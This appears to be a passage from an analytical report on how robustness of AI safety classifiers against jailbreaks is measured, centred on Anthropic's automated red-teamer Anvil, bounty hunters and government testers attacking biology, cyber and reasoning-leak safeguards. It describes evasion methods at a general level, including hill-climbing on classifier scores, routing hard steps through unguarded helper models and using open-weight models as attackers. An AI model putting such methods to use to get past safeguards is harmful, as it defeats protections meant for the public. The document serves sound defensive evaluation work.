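Gray Swan runs public contests with cash prizes to collect adaptive attacks from people. In its late November 2026 contest, which covered 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At an assumed 10 cents per attempt, one success would cost about $33 against the most resistant model and 88 cents against the least resistant. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking, which made the comparison fairer but prevented them from using what they knew about a particular company's safeguards.

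### Testing by the US and UK governments

Government testers have had far more access. According to Anthropic, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute each tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic gave them prototypes of the classifiers, models with different levels of protection, and a helpful-only model to show what a full harmful answer would look like. It also gave them descriptions of the system's design, lists of known weaknesses, and the detailed rules on which requests to block.

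Most importantly, they could see the classifiers' scores, which showed whether a change had brought an attack closer to getting through. They should therefore find weaknesses faster than an ordinary attacker, and their success does not show how long an outsider would need.

Some early versions of Anthropic's safeguards had weaknesses that let the testers avoid detection completely, and Anthropic patched them. After the testers developed a universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking that one attack. It also changed its filters in response to other universal jailbreaks aimed at its particular defences. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards when it described the work in September 2025.

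This is good evidence that outside testing changed the classifiers, but it doesn't show how much they improved. Anthropic's account doesn't include the number of attempts, hours or jailbreaks for any version, so readers can't tell whether later versions took longer to break. CAISI also gave no such figures when it praised the July 2026 safeguards.

Access for other kinds of testing has been narrower. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside evaluators used Anthropic's models through its standard API, with settings that stopped the company from storing their conversations. These settings protect the testers' independence, because a developer that could read their attacks could train a classifier to block them before the results came out.

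### What outsiders usually can't measure

Without the classifiers' scores, outsiders can't adjust the thresholds to compare two companies' classifiers at the same false-positive rate, so they can't tell whether one is better or just stricter. Claude Fable 5's perfect record on FAR.AI's test could be due partly to a better classifier and partly to a stricter threshold.

Independent evaluators can't measure false positives on real traffic, because only the developer can see it. Even a large collection of harmless prompts would not show how often a company's customers get blocked.

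These comparisons also usually lack a baseline without safeguards. Gleave acknowledged that FAR.AI had no unguarded version of most of the models it tested, so it couldn't check whether the jailbreaks made them less capable. Its graders also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Studies disagree about how much jailbreaks reduce capability. Gleave cites one that found they cut a model's accuracy by up to 92% and another, by Anthropic researchers, that found almost no loss in recent models.

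Outsiders also can't calculate how much a classifier reduced violations without results from the same model without the classifier. Counting blocked requests isn't enough, because when a classifier stops a request before the model answers, outsiders can't see whether the model would have refused it anyway.

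## Anthropic's Anvil tests, 2026

Anvil is an automated red-teaming system that Anthropic built on Claude and announced in November 2026. It runs many Claude sessions in parallel, and each session revises its requests in response to the model and classifiers it is attacking.

Anthropic tried Anvil on safeguards against three things: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and leaks of Claude's hidden reasoning. The leak tests best show how far a static result can be trusted. In those tests, Anthropic measured a series of classifier updates with replayed attacks, with Anvil, and on real traffic.

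### A series of updates measured three ways

Before it answers, a Claude model works through the problem in text that users do not normally see. Anyone who extracts that text could use it to train a rival model, so Anthropic runs classifiers to stop the text from leaking. In the tests, the guarded model worked on problems in mathematics, science and programming while Anvil tried to extract its reasoning. Anthropic scored each leak for completeness and counted only those above a set level.

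The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports these results:

| Test | What Anthropic counted | Guarded model | Earlier classifier | Later classifier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Share of replayed attacks missed | Not named | 31.5% | 0.4% | 79-fold fall |
| Adaptive | Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 | 3.4-fold rise |
| Adaptive | The same | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 | 3.0-fold rise |
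| Real traffic | Share of extractions that succeeded | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% | 2.3-fold fall |
| Real traffic | The same | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% | No ratio, since the later rate is zero |

The 79-fold fall is a relative reduction of 98.7%. Rounding alone makes the factor uncertain, because a miss rate that rounds to 0.4% could mean a 70-fold to 90-fold fall. If Anthropic counted each attack once, it must have replayed at least 223 attacks, since one miss in a smaller set would round to 0.5% or more. In a set of 250, a 0.4% miss rate would be one missed attack, and a second miss would have halved the factor.

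The adaptive figures have wide margins of error. Anthropic ran these tests with a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a problem with an approach that had worked before. Using the library cut the time for an evaluation from about a day to three hours without changing the ranking of the classifier versions. Half of the 79 sessions is about 40 successes for each version. If successes arrive at a constant rate, comparing two versions with 40 successes each gives a 95% interval of about 2.2- to 5.3-fold for the rise on Opus 5.5 and 1.9- to 4.7-fold for the rise on Fable 5.1. The later classifiers were therefore clearly harder for Anvil to beat, by a factor of roughly two to five.

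Giving Anvil a proven approach at the start also makes the test partly static. A classifier trained against those approaches would delay Anvil at the start of every session, but it might delay an attacker less if they started with a different approach.

### Why the figures cannot be converted into one another

The static result is a share of attacks, the adaptive result is a number of requests, and the traffic result is a share of attempts by whoever happened to be trying. It is tempting to put them on one scale anyway. If every request had the same independent chance p of success, and half the sessions succeeded within N requests, then

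(1 − p)ᴺ = ½, or p ≈ 0.693/N

On that assumption, the updates cut the chance of success per request by 71% on Opus 5.5 and 67% on Fable 5.1, far less than the 98.7% on replayed attacks. 智东西's wording doesn't make clear whether N counts the requests in one session or in all sessions combined, but the percentages are the same either way.

That assumption is wrong. Each request Anvil makes depends on what happened to the earlier ones in the session, so p changes as the session goes on. The result therefore has to stay a count of requests, which measures how long the search took and can't be converted into a fixed success rate.

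The same update can easily produce a large static gain and a small adaptive one. For example, an attacker might keep inventing new approaches, one in ten of which gets past the old classifier. The developer collects a few hundred known approaches and trains a new classifier until it stops nearly all of them. If the new classifier also stops two-thirds of the unfamiliar approaches that used to work, one in 30 now succeeds. The miss rate on the known approaches has fallen almost to zero, but the attacker needs only three times as many tries as before. 智东西 does not say whether Anthropic trained the later classifiers on the attacks it replayed. If it did, the 79-fold fall is little evidence of how well they stop unfamiliar attacks.

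The 33.8% from real traffic must be a share of the requests that Anthropic recognised as attempts to extract Fable 5.1's reasoning, because a third of all requests can't have been successful extractions. Attempts that Anthropic didn't recognise are therefore missing from both the successes and the total. If the better attackers learn to look more like ordinary customers, the measured success rate falls even though they still succeed. The rate also changes with the mix of skilled and unskilled attackers, as any rate on real traffic does, while the result on replayed attacks stays the same.

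The zero is the hardest of these figures to interpret, because 智东西 doesn't report the number of attempts. If 30 attempts had all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 10% by the 3/n rule. Lowering that limit to 0.4% would take about 750 failed attempts.

### Versions, dates and other changes

The three tests cannot be strictly compared. Anvil attacked Opus 5.5, but the traffic figures are for Opus 5, an earlier model. 智东西 names no model for the static test and gives no dates for any of the three, so the "earlier" classifier may not be the same one in every row of the table. Only Fable 5.1 has both an adaptive result and a traffic result.

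On Fable 5.1, extraction from real traffic fell to zero, but Anvil still succeeded in half its sessions after sending 3,764 requests. If both results come from the same classifier, a more persistent or more capable attacker could have done what real attackers did not. A developer that looked only at its traffic would have concluded that it had stopped extraction.

Which model ended up better protected also depends on the measure. With the earlier classifiers, Fable 5.1 looked weaker than the Opus models on both: Anvil needed fewer requests, and real attempts succeeded more often. With the later classifiers, Fable 5.1 was still the easier target for Anvil, by a factor of 2.4, but real attempts succeeded less often on it than on Opus 5. This difference might be due to the change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, a move by the more successful attackers from Fable to Opus, or a small number of attempts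 on Fable.

All five rows of the table show an improvement, and the usual reasons for doubt differ from row to row. Overfitting to known attacks could produce a good static result but would do less to slow Anvil down. Attackers giving up could produce a good traffic result but would not affect the replayed attacks. It is therefore hard to explain all five results unless the classifiers got better at stopping extraction.

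According to 智东西, Anthropic says it made several other improvements to its protections over the same period and so does not credit Anvil with the whole fall in successful attacks on real traffic. It claims only that the gains Anvil measured correlate with this fall. The correlation is weak evidence that the gains contributed to the fall, since any two things that improve over the same months will be correlated. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had released several updates at irregular intervals and successful extractions had dropped after each one.

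Anthropic could separate the causes by running the earlier classifier in shadow mode on current traffic. Suppose the later classifier lets through 8% of attempts and the earlier one would have let through 10% of the same attempts. Then most of the fall from 18.6% came from something other than the change in classifier, such as closed accounts or a change in who was attacking. This test still would not show how much Anvil contributed, because Anthropic might have found the same weaknesses by other means.

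The leak classifiers, which protect a model's reasoning, are also separate from the ones that block help with weapons, and the two face attackers with different needs. A business trying to copy a model needs many successful extractions, so even a modest fall in its success rate hinders it, whereas someone seeking help with a weapon such as a pathogen might need only a few answers.

### Anvil and human attackers on the same biology questions

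In May 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates, included developing a red-teaming method that would outperform the combined work of the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic declared the goal met on October 19, 2026.

Anthropic compared Anvil's jailbreaks with human submissions to the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. Anvil attacked the same eight questions on three generations of production classifiers, which makes 24 pairs of question and classifier. Anvil's best jailbreak was more severe than the best human submission in 23 pairs and equally severe in one.

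A result that lopsided is unlikely to be chance. The 24 pairs are not independent, since a jailbreak of one generation may well work on the next. But even if only the eight questions are independent, two evenly matched attackers would produce eight wins for Anvil only once in 256 times.

Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, against weeks or months for the bounties. In one bounty, 智东西 reports, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, with weaker ones for three others. The 430 hours are people's working time, while Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time, during which many sessions ran at once. Comparing results for the same number of requests is fairer, and Anvil also did better on that measure, with a higher average severity.

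The human testers had also submitted a few candidate universal jailbreaks in the latest bounty. Anthropic compared the two best with three that Anvil had found. Anvil's were more severe on average and in the worst case.

Human testers still found attack strategies that Anvil missed. Anthropic had Claude read samples of both sets of attacks and group them into 54 strategies. Anvil used 30 of the 48 strategies that people used, or 63%, and six that they did not. It scored higher than people on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. The 18 strategies that only people used had a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for the six that only Anvil used. The 18 were therefore mostly weaker, but someone who worked on them might make them stronger. A developer that had replaced its human testers with Anvil would have missed these 18, a third of the known strategies.

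This complicates Anthropic's claim to have met its goal. Anvil plainly beat the best individual submissions, but whether it beat the participants' "collective contributions" depends on how much weight the extra human strategies deserve. Anthropic judged Anvil's findings more substantial in aggregate. In the roadmap, Anthropic also hoped that such a method would help it stay ahead of state-sponsored teams, which a contest with bounty hunters does not test.

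The biology results also rank the attackers rather than the classifiers. Anvil attacked three generations of classifiers in turn, so Anthropic could report whether the newest took longer to break or let through less harmful answers. Neither the roadmap nor 智东西 gives results by generation. Anvil could have had the same 23 wins out of 24 even if it found equally severe jailbreaks in all three generations, in which case two rounds of updates would have made no difference against this attacker.

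### Requests before the first leak

Human experts also tried to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. According to 智东西, Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while the experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many.

That ratio is based on only one event for each side. If each side's rate of discovery was constant, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 6 to more than 9,000. Anvil was almost certainly more efficient per request, but the ratio could easily have been 30 or 2,000 instead of 235.

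The experts took a little over 27 hours to find their first leak and averaged about one request a second, so they must have sent most of the requests automatically. The number of requests therefore overstates how hard they had to work.

The number of problems Anvil succeeded on is better evidence. By the time it had sent as many requests as the human experts needed for their first leak, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 target problems. In total, it sent about 132,000 requests in 649 sessions, while the experts sent roughly 2.04 million. The experts' worst leaks were about as serious as Anvil's, but the experts reached that level more slowly and on fewer problems.

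### What a failed human search is worth

Several earlier claims about Anthropic's classifiers are based on searches that found no serious jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues relied on thousands of hours of such searching in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues claimed strong protection in January 2026 after more than 1,700 hours. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the searchers were to find a serious jailbreak if one existed.

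Let e be the chance, before any testing, that a serious weakness exists, and let d be the chance that the testers would find it if it did. If they find nothing, the chance that a weakness exists becomes

e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

An estimate of 80% for e seems reasonable, given how often people have broken such systems. If the testers would find nine weaknesses in ten, their failure to find one lowers the chance that one exists to 29%. If they would find three in ten, the months of testing lower it only to 74%.

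Anvil's results suggest that d was lower than the number of hours implied. In the 2026 bounty, the classifier withstood 430 hours of work on most of the questions. Anvil then did better on the same questions within two days, so the bounty participants had missed weaknesses that were already there. The number of hours measures how much effort went in, but without something like Anvil for comparison, nobody could tell how much that effort could find.

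This does not prove the earlier claims false. Anvil attacked the production classifiers of 2026, not the 2025 prototype, which refused so much harmless traffic that it may have been hard to beat. The models that power Anvil also did not exist in 2025. A search by skilled people then may have fairly represented that year's attackers, and its result would have been correct for 2025 but out of date by 2026. The claims that have held up worst treat a failed search as evidence of a lasting property of the classifier.

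Most of the earlier claims concerned universal jailbreaks, and a severe jailbreak for one question is not universal. The Anvil tests did find three universal jailbreaks, but 智东西 does not report how many of the eight questions each one covered, so it is unclear whether they meet the definition that Cunningham and colleagues used.

### Eleven breaks or two

In the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic asked attackers to get a guarded model to carry out a whole task in a simulated environment without triggering the classifiers. It brought in two outside expert teams, who spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests but found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

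The experts did report success on individual tasks. Six tasks and four versions of the guarded service made 24 pairs. The experts tried 22 of them and reported breaking 11, or 50%. When Anthropic read the records, it found that in nine of those 11 cases the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic's strict rule requires the guarded model to do every step itself, so under that rule the experts broke two of the 22 pairs, or 9%.

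The records and the classifier did not change. A developer that compared a loose count for its old classifier with a strict count for its new one could report a fall from 50% to 9%, an 82% reduction, without improving anything.

There are good arguments for both rules. The strict count is better for judging the classifier itself, because it excludes successes in which the unguarded helper did the difficult part and the classifier had no chance to stop it. But real attackers have no reason to follow that rule. They can take whatever the guarded model gives them and get the rest elsewhere, so a classifier protects nobody if it allows the hard step and blocks only the routine last one.

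Testers could settle much of this by giving the helper model the same tasks without access to the guarded one. If the helper alone completed ten of the 22, the guarded model added almost nothing to the experts' 11. If the helper alone completed two, the guarded model made the difference in the other nine, and the strict rule misses most of the danger. 智东西 reports no such test.

Anvil broke all 24 pairs under the strict rule and took between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first break. It did better than the experts under either rule, by 100% to 50% under one and 100% to 9% under the other.

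### How many more messages the safeguards cost

Anthropic also ran Anvil against guarded Opus 5 on four sets of cybersecurity tasks. One set, ExploitBench V8, has 41 tasks that require exploiting past flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Another, ExploitGym, uses past flaws in open-source software. Anvil got Opus 5 to complete the great majority of the tasks. On ExploitBench, the hardest set, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task.

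Opus 5's safeguards raised the number of messages that tasks typically took, although its violation rate alone would suggest that it had hardly any protection. When Anthropic repeated the tests with the safeguards switched off, most tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 when they were on. The largest increase was 28-fold, but the two ranges suggest that something like tenfold was more typical.

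Unlike most outside tests, this comparison has a baseline in which the same attacker attempts the same tasks with the same model but no safeguards. Without that baseline, the figure of 2,800 messages would make the safeguards look stronger than they are, because exploiting a browser is difficult and would have taken some of those messages anyway.

Sending ten times as many messages could turn a day's work into two weeks for a person typing, but a program can send them overnight. The extra messages are a bigger obstacle if the company watches for attacks and closes attackers' accounts. If each message carries a one-in-1,000 chance of closure, an attacker who needs 100 messages finishes 90% of the time, but one who needs 2,800 finishes only 6% of the time. Anvil presumably faced no such risk, since Anthropic was running it against its own models, so its results leave out the protection that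 account closures add.

### What Anvil could see

Anvil seems to have had better information than an outside attacker. 智东西 reports that Anthropic's previous automated system had no tools for probing the classifier's scores or exploring complex strategies, which implies that Anvil has both. Someone attacking Claude from outside learns only whether a request was blocked.

Seeing the score can make a very large difference. If a blocked request needs four particular changes to score below the threshold, and one change in ten is useful, an attacker who can see the score can keep each useful change and needs about 40 tries. An attacker who sees only that the request is still blocked has to make all four changes at once, which has a one-in-10,000 chance on any try. Real outsiders do better because they can reason about why a request failed, but they still have much less information.

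The Anvil tests were closer to a stress test with privileged access, like the one government testers ran when Anthropic let them see its classifiers' scores. Anvil could also start from strategies that Anthropic's researchers supplied. Its times and request counts are therefore not estimates of what an outsider would need. They also don't set an upper limit on what attackers can do, because Anvil worked for hours or days and a determined group could work for months.

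Anthropic could easily measure part of this by running Anvil again with the scores hidden and counting how many more requests it needs. If the number rose tenfold, much of the classifiers' protection would come from keeping the scores secret. If it hardly changed, Anvil's results would apply almost directly to outsiders who have an equally capable model.

The comparison between Anvil and its predecessor comes close to such an experiment, but the two systems differ in more than one way. On a set of 124 cybersecurity tasks, with similar budgets, Anvil succeeded on 118 and its predecessor on 75. The 43 additional successes could come from seeing the scores, from better strategies or from both.

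### Keeping the attacker the same

Those two results also show how much a violation rate depends on the attacker. On the same tasks, the older system succeeded 60% of the time and Anvil succeeded 95% of the time. If a developer had tested one version of a classifier with Anvil and the next version with the older system, it would have measured a drop in violations of more than a third, even if the two versions were equally robust.

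In practice the error is more likely to run the other way. Anthropic found that Anvil usually succeeds more often when a more capable Claude model powers it. A company that tests every new classifier with its best current model is therefore using a stronger attacker each time. The invented success rates below show what can happen:

| Classifier | Older attacking model | Newer attacking model |
|---|---|---|
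| Old version | 40% | 80% |
| New version | 10% | 40% |

The new classifier cuts violations by 75% against the older attacker and by half against the newer one. A developer that tested the old version last year and the new version this year, each with the best attacker of the day, would record a 40% violation rate both times and might wrongly conclude that the update had failed. The unchanged rate does mean that users are no safer than they were a year ago, because the attackers improved as fast as the classifier did. To learn both things, the developer has to test both versions with both attackers.

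智东西 does not say which Claude model powered Anvil in the tests on hidden reasoning, or whether Anthropic used the same one throughout. If Anthropic switched to a stronger model partway through, the threefold rise in requests understates how much the classifiers improved.

Anthropic uses Anvil both to find weaknesses to fix and to measure whether the fixes worked. After enough rounds, a classifier may become very good at stopping Anvil in particular, just as it can overfit to a fixed set of prompts. Skye and Eam (2026) guarded against this problem in an experiment inspired by Anvil, described in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. They had OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol repair the safety training of a small open model and let it test its work on 338 questions any number of times, but kept another 337 questions unused until it had committed to a final version. The equivalent for a classifier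 would be an attacker that played no part in its development, such as human testers or another company's model. The 18 strategies that only people used suggest that such an attacker would find something new.

Outsiders who want a system like Anvil need a capable model that will carry out attacks. Claude's safeguards mostly prevent it from doing so. When Anthropic left them on for the model powering Anvil, they blocked up to 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Attackers can run an open-weight model without such safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers can therefore become easier to beat as open-weight models get better at attacking, even if the classifiers don't change.
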